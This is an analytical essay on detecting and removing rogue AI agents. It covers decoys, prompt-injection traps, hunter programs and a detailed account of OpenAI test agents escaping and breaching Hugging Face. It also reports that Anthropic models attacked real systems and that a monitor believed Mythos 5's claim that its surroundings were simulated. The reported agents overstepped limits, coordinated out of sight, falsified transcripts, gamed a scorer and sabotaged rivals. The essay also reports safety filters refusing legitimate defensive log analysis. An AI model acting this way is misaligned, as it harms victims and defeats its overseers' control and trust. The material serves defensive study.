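Defenders could draw on far more computing power. In September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That one site had about 70 times the power the rogue chips would use. The gap in computing power would be even wider, because newer chips do more work per watt than an H100.

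The agents would also have to keep growing to avoid falling further behind. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, from October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. To keep their share of the world's total, the agents would have to double their own computing power about as often while defenders tried to take it away.

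Most of the world's AI chips are already serving customers or training models, so defenders could use them only if their owners agreed or a government forced them to. A tenth of Colossus 2 would still provide seven times the rogue agents' total computing power. Defenders could use it to run the best existing model over payment records, cloud accounts and network logs on a scale that the agents could not match. But those records belong to thousands of separate companies, and defenders would still need the right to read them, however many chips they had.

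## Specialised detectors, traps and programs that hunt agents

Defenders who have the right to read every record still have to work out which records come from rogue agents. A simple program may be able to detect an agent that is far better than it at hacking and deception. The program only has to measure one thing that the agent can't avoid producing and that innocent users seldom produce.

### Traces that are costly to hide

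The best traces, such as electricity use, are those an agent can suppress only by giving up some of its speed or reach. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip assumed above, a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, several times what it draws when idle. An agent that controls the server can falsify the server's reports of how busy it is, but not the reading on a separate meter. It could run the chips at a tenth of their capacity to avoid setting off an alarm, but it would then get roughly a tenth of the work done. The meter uses no AI, but it helps only with machines that should be lightly loaded, because a heavy load is normal on a server that runs models all day.

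Connections between machines can also reveal an agent. An agent on a device without a GPU, like many copies of the Toronto worm, has to keep querying a model on another machine. A printer normally contacts only a few machines, so a simple rule can flag a printer that keeps contacting a GPU server. The rule still works when the traffic is encrypted, because it doesn't depend on what the messages contain.

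Copies of the same model also tend to make the same arbitrary choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their part of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If rogue copies tended to choose the same file names, a text search could find many of the copies. Defenders could run the same open-weight model in a laboratory to learn its habits in advance. Anthropic expects agents in the wild to vary more because they will have different histories.

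The harness leaves traces too, and a more capable model does not necessarily remove them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake service whose log contained three planted credentials in different formats. Some harnesses automatically mask text that looks like a secret before the model reads it. Hermes Agent, for example, leaves only the first six and last four characters of certain keys, so an agent that tries to log in with a key shortened this way reveals its harness. Each harness also has its own time limit, so the service left one request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure when the caller gave up or moved on. Rules fixed before the test correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

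Other traps in the study identified the agent's model, mostly by requiring the agent to enter the model's name in order to connect, which looked like an ordinary technical requirement. Many agents first tried the name of a retired model, so the researchers ignored a list of common false names and took the first plausible name that remained. This identified the right model, out of 15, in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the trap. Comparing writing styles by how often short sequences of letters occurred was right in only 36% to 54% of runs, compared with 7% for guessing. Using the style comparison when no valid name was available raised accuracy to 90% to 92%.

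An agent can lie about its name. When the researchers told six models to do so, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. The style comparison still identified the right model in 77% of runs when the agent lied. However, it relied on writing samples from all six models, so it could not have identified a model that had not been sampled. The study also included few of the most capable closed models, because most would have refused to carry out the attacks.

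Once investigators know which model an agent runs on, they can tell whether any company can look for the account behind the attack. Traces that don't depend on understanding an agent's reasoning will also become more valuable as newer models become harder to monitor, a trend AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Screening ten million accounts

In the earlier example of a cloud company's automatic rule, false alarms outnumbered catches by about ten to one. A second check can improve on that. Suppose a larger company has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to rogue agents. A detector that is cheap to run catches 90% of the agents but also flags 1% of innocent accounts. A second check, which costs more to run, also catches 90% of the agents it examines but flags only 0.1% of innocent accounts. In this example, the two checks' errors are independent.

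| Method | Accounts the expensive check examines | Rogue accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap detector alone | None | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Expensive check alone | 10 million | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Cheap detector, then expensive check | About 100,000 | 81 | About 100 |

A flag from the cheap detector is not enough reason to cut off an account, because only about one in 1,100 flagged accounts is rogue. Among accounts that the second check also flags, 45% are rogue, which is high enough for a person to look at each case. Using both checks misses nine more agents than using the expensive check alone, but flags about a hundredth as many innocent customers. If a capable model costs $1 to review an account, reviewing only the flagged accounts also cuts the cost of review from $10 million to about $100,000.

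A more capable model is therefore most useful on the flagged cases, and it can also make flagging more accounts practical. Suppose the company made the cheap detector sensitive enough to catch 99% of agents, but it then flagged 5% of innocent accounts. After the same second check, 89 rogue accounts and about 500 innocent ones would still be flagged. If a better model cut the second check's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, only about 50 innocent accounts would remain. Compared with the original setup, the company would catch eight more agents and bother half as many innocent customers, but it would have to review five times as many accounts.

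No model at the second stage can catch an agent that the first stage missed. Repeating the process every day may not help either, because agents that escaped the first-stage detector once will probably escape it again. Finding them requires looking for a different trace, since reviewing another 100,000 accounts at random would have only about a one in ten chance of including any of the 10 agents that the original detector missed.

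The assumption of independence is also optimistic. Suppose that 1% of the innocent accounts flagged at the first stage belong to customers who run AI agents all day, and that both checks wrongly flag these accounts. About 1,100 innocent accounts would then remain alongside the 81 rogue ones. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence from the first. If the first uses network traffic, for example, the second could use payment records, or an employee could phone the customer.

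An early measurement suggests that AI agents can be rare among attackers. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade set up honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable servers with no legitimate users. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks and identified eight possible AI agents, or about one per million attempts. The servers' responses contained hidden instructions that an ordinary bot would not understand, and the researchers timed how long each visitor took to follow them. Their own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type.

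A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 81,000 of those attempts. The comparison with accounts is rough, because a single bot can make thousands of attempts. The figure is also old, and AI attacks are more common now. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late August 2026, both criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI attacks released only that July.

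### Decoys that agents have a reason to touch

Decoys can reduce false alarms, because an innocent customer has little reason to touch one. If 90% of the rogue agents in the example tried a planted password, and only one innocent customer in a million did, the company would catch 90 agents with about 10 false alarms and would not need the expensive check.

The first decoys designed for AI agents relied on prompt injection, which means planting text that a model may mistake for instructions. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, October 2024) introduced Mantis, which offers intruders fake services such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an agent tries to exploit one, the server's reply contains instructions that a human operator can't see on the screen. These can trap the agent in an endless series of pointless tasks, or get it to open a connection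 that lets defenders take over the attacker's machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against agents built on GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, August 2025) reported protecting all 11 practice machines tested. Most of its 15 techniques did not use prompt injection, and some of these exploited agents' limited memory.

Those results are now out of date as a measure of how easily agents fall for planted instructions. In late 2026 Pasquini and colleagues tested a well-known injection on five newer models, using it to try to get each model to reveal its name. It failed in all 30 runs, while the ordinary-looking field got the true name in 14 of 15. In every injection run that the researchers analysed for signs of suspicion, the agent recognised the trick. This doesn't prove that Mantis would fail today, since the test used one published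 injection for a different purpose. But the whole industry aims to train models to resist such text, so defenders who rely on planted instructions will probably have to keep finding new wording.

Another kind of planted text works because the model recognises it as dangerous. The security firm Tracebit places forbidden requests, such as one for instructions on making anthrax, next to passwords and keys. An agent that reads such a "context bomb" often stops working because its developer has trained it to refuse these requests. Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that this works only against agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to use local models without them. Rogue agents could also run on open-weight models without guardrails.

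Tracebit's basic product is the canary, a fake credential that alerts the defender when anyone uses it. Canaries don't depend on the agent having guardrails, so they might still alert the defender when a context bomb fails. In *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), the company says an earlier test showed that canaries reliably detected ten frontier models attacking a cloud account. SecurityBrief UK reported that no agent in the company's later tests completed an attack without triggering at least one canary. Tracebit sells canaries, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

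Roh and colleagues went further by diverting attackers from the real target. Before each attack, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 studied a web application's source code and planned fake pages and credentials. Fixed code then ran the plan without calling a model. When a visitor used a fake credential, opened a fake page or sent an attack to a spot the planners had predicted, the code redirected all that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

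| Attacker and number of tasks | Broke into the real application, no decoys | Broke into the real application, with decoys | Broke into only the copy, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The attacks often worked, but on the wrong target. Against the first 40 applications, ARTEX made a median of six requests before the code identified it as an attacker, which took about 27 seconds. The planners had correctly predicted the vulnerable part of only 22 of the 39 applications they planned for, so the defence could succeed without finding the flaw the attacker would use. Planning cost a little over $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

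This is good evidence against the frontier-access claim for this task, because better models than Opus 4.8 existed by November 2026. It is weaker evidence about parity, because the experiments did not test a weak planner against a much stronger attacker. Opus 4.8 planned the defence against itself and against ARTEX, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. As an attacker, Opus 4.8 got past the defence five times and never reported a planted secret as real, whereas ARTEX reported planted secrets as real in 30 of 110 valid runs across two versions of the defence. The two attackers had different harnesses and instructions, so capability may not fully explain the difference.

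The experiment had other limits. Each attacker tried each task only once under each defence, and nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the first set of decoys did not count or never took place. The experiment also ensured that all of an attacker's requests appeared to come from the same visitor. A real agent could appear to be a new visitor by switching address, and a population of agents on thousands of hijacked devices would have thousands of addresses.

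Roh and colleagues did not test whether simply blocking the attackers would have worked as well. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the value of a decoy from that of fixing the underlying flaw, though only in a small laboratory study with a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent stole the protected records in all 20 sessions when a web service leaked a real key, and in none when Ghifiardi closed the leak. Replacing the real key with a fake one could not reduce thefts further, but it let the system identify the agent and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions.

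In the earlier growth model, closing the leak raises *p*, the share of new infections that defenders block. The fake key can raise *d*, the removal rate, if it leads defenders to the machine the agent is attacking from.

Where defenders place a decoy can matter more than how cleverly they design it. In an earlier trial by Ghifiardi, a slightly larger model found a real leaked key and ignored the decoys beside it. Roh and colleagues cite a similar result for AgentTrap, a system that placed decoys next to a working route into the target. AgentTrap reduced the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%.

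The spread of AI assistants could weaken the assumption that innocent users leave decoys alone. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the right key but found the fake one, used it instead and lost access. That agent ran on a small model, and a better one might not have made the mistake. Still, an easily reversed response, such as the 15-minute block in this study, is safer than deleting whatever touched the decoy.

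Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study in which an attacking agent identified 97% of open-source honeypots when it had detailed advice on what to look for, compared with 19% without it. But recognising a trap may not be enough to protect the agent. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security firm Horizon3.ai, concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. It draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that covered 21 models and 10,962 decisions. According to Roh and colleagues, that study found that agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognised. A population of agents that learned to avoid suspicious machines would also have fewer machines to spread to, and owners could make real servers look like honeypots.

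### Programs that compete with agents for machines

Decoys work only when an agent comes to them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers going after the agents instead. It examines three options that the United States might be able to use quickly and by itself if a rogue AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

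One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space to create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option is to shut down the internet, for example by disabling the root servers of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States, but a capable AI could store the numerical addresses it needs. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Neither option requires any AI, and either could do more harm than all but the worst outbreaks.

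The third option is specialised AI, which Vermeer divides into two types. One type, "digital vermin", would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into machines, stay there and modify themselves as the rogue AI fought back. Ideally they would have a kill switch, although the rogue AI might find it and use it against them.

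A program needs no intelligence to waste a computer's processing power, and little to spread to neglected devices, as Mozi showed. But more capable agents might close the flaw they entered through, and the vermin would then need another way in. Finding one might require a model about as good as the agents' own.

The benefit would also be modest. Suppose the vermin took half the computing power of every infected machine, and the speed of the agents' model limited their growth. A population that had doubled every three days would then double every six, the same slowdown as blocking half of new infections would produce. No copies of the agents would disappear, and the owner of each infected machine would have a second unwanted program. On a GPU server that a hospital or a power company needed, the vermin could do more damage than an agent that was trying to avoid attention.

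### From Welchia to hunter-killers

Vermeer's other type, "hunter/killer AI", would spread from machine to machine and delete any copies of the rogue AI it found. The idea is attractive because the hunters could multiply as fast as their targets, while human defenders who clean 1,000 machines a day would fall behind as an outbreak grew.

A simple version of this appeared in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Within about a week, an unknown author released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004. But it generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged networks, and the US State Department had to shut down a network for several hours in September to remove it.

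Welchia did not need to be sophisticated, because Blaster did not defend itself. A similar program might work against agents that share a recognisable file and leave their entry route open. But a hunter can do harm by spreading, as Welchia did, even when it identifies its target correctly. Defenders can avoid this harm by distributing the hunter through a channel they already control, such as a software company's update service, which also means the hunter does not have to break in.

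A hunter would need more skill against agents that fight back. According to Vermeer, it would have to be able to break into machines, defeat an adaptive opponent and remain under human control. He suspects that the last two may be incompatible, because a hunter that has to respect limits could lose to an agent that doesn't. The defenders' advantage in computing power might compensate for those limits, but only if additional computing power makes the hunters more effective at the tasks that matter. It would not help them enter a machine that the agents had sealed.

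Vermeer judges specialised AI "relatively more likely to be effective" than the other two options, but considers it highly speculative and warns that it could also get out of control. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential.

Anthropic's study includes the closest thing to an experiment on agents fighting for control of a machine. In each run, three copies of the same Claude model received conflicting orders to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, they often assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

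In many runs, one agent won by revoking the others' access to the server. The newer Mythos models often locked their rivals out early, but in some runs the winner later restored access and the run ended in a truce. Of all runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without any settlement.

All three agents in each run used the same model, so the experiment does not show whether a stronger model would beat a weaker one. It does suggest that revoking access first can matter more than better reasoning. An owner who still has administrator rights can revoke an agent's access with a single command, and a basic script can do it on thousands of machines at once. A hunter needs close to the agents' level of skill mainly when the owner has lost those rights or can't be found.

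The truces are encouraging for companies whose agents interfere with one another, but less so for anyone planning to use hunters. A hunter that can reconsider its orders might agree to a truce with its target. One trained never to agree to a truce might keep escalating, as the older models often did, on a machine that somebody else depends on. Anthropic found that the ability to settle conflicts did not simply improve with other capabilities, so a more capable model would not necessarily be a safer hunter.

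Hunters would also raise false alarms, as any detector does. If they inspected a billion computers and mistook legitimate AI software for a rogue agent on 0.1% of them, they would wrongly attack a million computers. A cloud company that wrongly suspends a customer can restore the account the same day, but if a hunter deletes software without the owner's knowledge, there may be nobody who knows what it removed. Mantis's option of taking over the attacker's computer carries a similar risk in an outbreak, because that computer would often belong to another victim.

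## What defenders needed in the Hugging Face intrusion

Programs that hunt rogue agents are still hypothetical, but in July 2026 Hugging Face had to defend itself against hundreds of agents running on some of the most capable AI models. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The models on both sides are known, so the incident allows a rare comparison of attackers' and defenders' capabilities.

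The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Scanned the network inside OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 to 7 | Had taken over an internal service and overloaded it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
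| July 8 | Reached the public internet | |
| July 11 to 13 | Compromised parts of Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unidentified AI agents |
| July 17 | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | Gained wider access inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | | The two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident |
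| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 13 hours of first running their own code at Hugging Face, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

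### Finding the intrusion and shutting it out

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, most of which are harmless. The company says it discovered the attack when this system connected several suspicious signals. The disclosure doesn't name the model, so this is evidence that AI was useful, but not of how capable it had to be.

The system was also slower than it could have been. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and that nobody had a complete picture during the attack. July 11 and 12 fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. That change has more to do with how quickly staff are alerted than with how well the software reasons.

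To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the two flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Engineers would do the same after a break-in by people. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials that it had no particular reason to think the agents had taken. When credentials are easy to replace, defenders need to know less about which ones were stolen.

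It is unclear how severely the agents tested this containment. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator they identified. They don't know why. The attack continued into July 13 but was much weaker by then, so Hugging Face may have been shutting out agents whose numbers were already falling.

### The best models refused to help

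Hugging Face then had to work out what the attacking agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used AI agents to reconstruct the sequence, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team first tried frontier models hosted by other companies. The work required sending those models large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face, the safeguards did not distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one.

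The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. It was a compressed version, according to noze. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials it contained, within the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

Alex Stamos, the chief product officer of the AI security company Corridor, blamed the refusals on restrictions from the White House. The US government had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable in June, and Anthropic restored it two weeks later with a new safeguard that it said would reject some harmless requests. The safeguard could explain why Fable refused, but it is unclear from the account whether Opus had it too.

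The filters that block such requests can also stop attacks. Anthropic later ran its own filters, called cyber classifiers, on records of three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies during tests. The classifiers would have blocked all three attacks. They flagged more than 40% of each model's turns even when they were given only its actions and not the instructions describing a hacking exercise. A filter this sensitive will also tend to stop somebody who pastes the same attack into a chat window to ask what it does. Telling that person from an attacker may depend more on knowing who is asking than on reading the text better.

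### Why this counts against parity

The defenders' model was clearly weaker than the attackers'. CAISI had found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, while the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model in July. In the earlier notation, *r* was close to *f* and the defenders' model was well below both, so *T* was less than *r* for reconstructing this attack. This contradicts the parity claim. It also contradicts the frontier-access claim, since the defenders finished the reconstruction after losing access to frontier models.

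The result makes sense because reading a log is easier than carrying out the attack it records. The agents had to discover flaws in unfamiliar systems, whereas Hugging Face's analysts could see which commands had worked. The log also stayed the same while they read it, since an agent that has left cannot react to an investigation, although it may have tampered with the evidence beforehand.

This evidence comes from one task in one incident. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for the analysis, and nobody tested GLM-5.2 and a frontier model on the same log under the same conditions. Claude might have been faster or found something that GLM-5.2 missed. The team tried the hosted models first, presumably because it expected them to do the work well.

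The case also doesn't show how much weaker the defenders' model could have been. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether a smaller company could manage with Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU and had copied itself in Palisade's tests. Nobody has tested that on this log. Most victims have neither Hugging Face's hardware nor its experience running large models, and that might be the practical obstacle for them.

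The analysis did not reveal whose agents they were. On July 16 Hugging Face still did not know which model they ran on. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own records contained both that account and the address of an OpenAI server. The companies worked out whose agents they were by comparing their records. A more capable model at either company could not have made that comparison without the other's records.

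### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI's experience counts against the view that ordinary defences are enough. It had excellent models, a professional security team and control of the machines its agents ran on, yet it did not connect the agents with the attack until nine days after they had entered Hugging Face. Even the alert on July 19 was about unusual account activity by agents in later tests, not the attack.

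There had been earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. Staff investigating the June 27 alert traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were passing messages through an internal service, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of that service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the incident-response leaders did not then know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

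The agents' return to the internet supports the argument that fixed defences fail against agents that adapt. OpenAI had fixed one route, but agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online early on July 6. They then exploited another previously unknown flaw. But OpenAI could have stopped the agents without predicting their next route by leaving the test switched off. It resumed testing because its staff had misjudged what they had found.

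OpenAI's strongest evidence for AI monitoring is a counterfactual claim about a system it now has, which checks models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says that if this system had been running at the time, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already had such monitoring in July, but focused it on the agents that help its staff write code rather than on research tests.

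The claim is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But the claim is OpenAI's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for, and the report doesn't include how capable the monitoring model is or how many false alarms it raises. The claim therefore supports using AI to monitor agents, but it doesn't show that the monitoring AI has to be as capable as they are.

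It also has little bearing on defenders outside OpenAI. OpenAI can read its agents' reasoning because it runs the model, but Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems. Anyone facing agents that ran on stolen or open weights would have the same limited view.

After the July 19 alert, delay did more damage than any lack of insight. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from a storage service and created an administrator account. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert from its new monitors is a false alarm. Under that rule, the pause on July 19 would have started about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

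Responders used conventional methods to clean up. Over the following hours, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running.

### Reading 70,000 messages

The best evidence that defenders need very capable AI comes from the investigation after the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish how the agents had behaved and why. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person working full time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

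The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and frequently failed to highlight the most important findings. They also made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

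GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading the messages might encourage it to side with the other agents. The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

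A better model would probably have helped. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, so the weakness was in judgement rather than the data. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time available.

The model didn't necessarily have to be more capable than the agents it was studying. A less capable model from another company, with no part in the attack, might have been easier to trust, and the investigators could have looked more closely wherever the two models disagreed. Some of their checks were simple. For example, to find out whether their collection of transcripts was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity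 on the message board.

The two investigations also had different aims. To lock the agents out, Hugging Face needed to know which machines and credentials they had touched. Wijk and colleagues wanted to know what the agents were trying to do, how they had organised themselves and whether they had concealed anything. During an outbreak, defenders could start removing agents without understanding their motives, much as Hugging Face did. To judge what the agents might do next, or whether a group that had gone quiet had stopped, they would need the harder kind of analysis that Wijk and colleagues did.

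### What Anthropic missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day the company had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet.

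Anthropic's AI-run search missed a fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR. One of the missing transcripts recorded an attack in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Since the search never included these transcripts, correcting the oversight called for a complete list of the tests that might have had internet access rather than a better reader of transcripts.

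Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It used a detector that needs little compute to select transcripts for a check that needs much more, on a scale that no human team could attempt, but it covered only past activity.

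Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had noticed sooner. The company had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had models capable of reviewing transcripts but gave them too few to review.

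Anthropic reached two of the three victim organisations it had identified in July, and neither had detected the intrusion. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that security fundamentals still decide the outcome of incidents like these. Sophos sells security products, but the details of these intrusions support his argument.

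One automatic defence worked against a frontier model, but too slowly to protect everyone. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. PyPI's own security systems detected the package without help from Anthropic and removed it after about an hour. By then 15 machines had installed and run it, including a security company's malware scanner, from which the model stole credentials.

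### When a monitor believes the agent

In Anthropic's tests of its own monitors, one monitor failed for lack of capability. It used Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model than Mythos 5, to review transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as causing no real harm.

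When Anthropic removed the attacker's written reasoning and showed the same monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. The less capable model could recognise the attack once it was no longer shown that reasoning. This is relevant to the parity debate because detection improved without a more capable monitor.

This fix would probably have failed in another of the incidents, where an internal research model broke into a company, realised that the target was real and stopped. The model's actions looked much like those in an ordinary hacking exercise, and the monitor caught them only because the model had written about the harm it had done. Running the monitor twice, with the reasoning and without it, might catch both cases but would raise more false alarms. Anthropic did not report testing this.

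Anthropic had also been too trusting. In July, it wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It reached this conclusion partly by changing the evidence in the transcripts and rerunning the model to see whether it acted differently. Defenders can do this only if they can run the agents' model themselves.

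### Which failures better AI would have prevented

| Failure | Kind | Would a more capable model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude would not analyse Hugging Face's log | Access | No, the models were already capable enough |
| OpenAI let testing continue after two alerts | Attention | Perhaps, as an adviser, but staff already had reason to stop |
| Anthropic's search left out some transcripts | Attention | Only if it had noticed the gap |
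| Companies used weak passwords | Ordinary security | Not needed |
| OpenAI's rebuilt service had another unknown flaw | Ordinary security and capability | Perhaps, by finding the flaw first |
| The monitor believed Mythos 5 | Capability | Perhaps, but hiding the reasoning also helped |
| GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in the investigation | Capability | Probably |

OpenAI and Anthropic lacked a monitor pointed at the right tests and a rule about what to do when it raised an alarm. They could have had both with the models they already owned. AI is supposed to prevent failures of attention, since a model can read every transcript without getting bored, and both companies have responded to the incidents by having AI read much more. But this is mainly a matter of scale.

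A more capable model would most clearly have reduced errors in interpreting what the agents meant, but those errors delayed the response the least. Unknown flaws matter more, because one let the agents back onto the internet after OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem.

The safeguards that ship with public models were also missing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, both companies had removed them to measure what the underlying models could do. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses for its public coding agent can reduce how often a model compromises systems in such tests to less than 1% of the usual rate. Rogue agents could run without such safeguards.

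### How the incident differs from an outbreak

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably more capable than those in a hidden population of rogue agents would be, because they ran on frontier models and used OpenAI's computing power. If a less capable defender could reconstruct their attack, it should also be able to reconstruct attacks by weaker agents that leave an equally good record.

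In other respects the intrusion was much easier to defend against than an outbreak would be. The agents were not trying to survive in the wild. Many had test tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents determined to persist might have tried harder to hide from Hugging Face, or left copies of themselves on its machines.

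The models also stayed on servers that OpenAI controlled, even when the agents acted on systems elsewhere. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. It found and stopped one leftover version on July 29, but it did not have to look for copies on other people's machines. Hugging Face could not shut down the models itself, and if the weights had escaped, no one could have shut down every copy centrally. The incident therefore provides no estimate of the removal rate defenders could achieve across thousands of machines belonging to other people.

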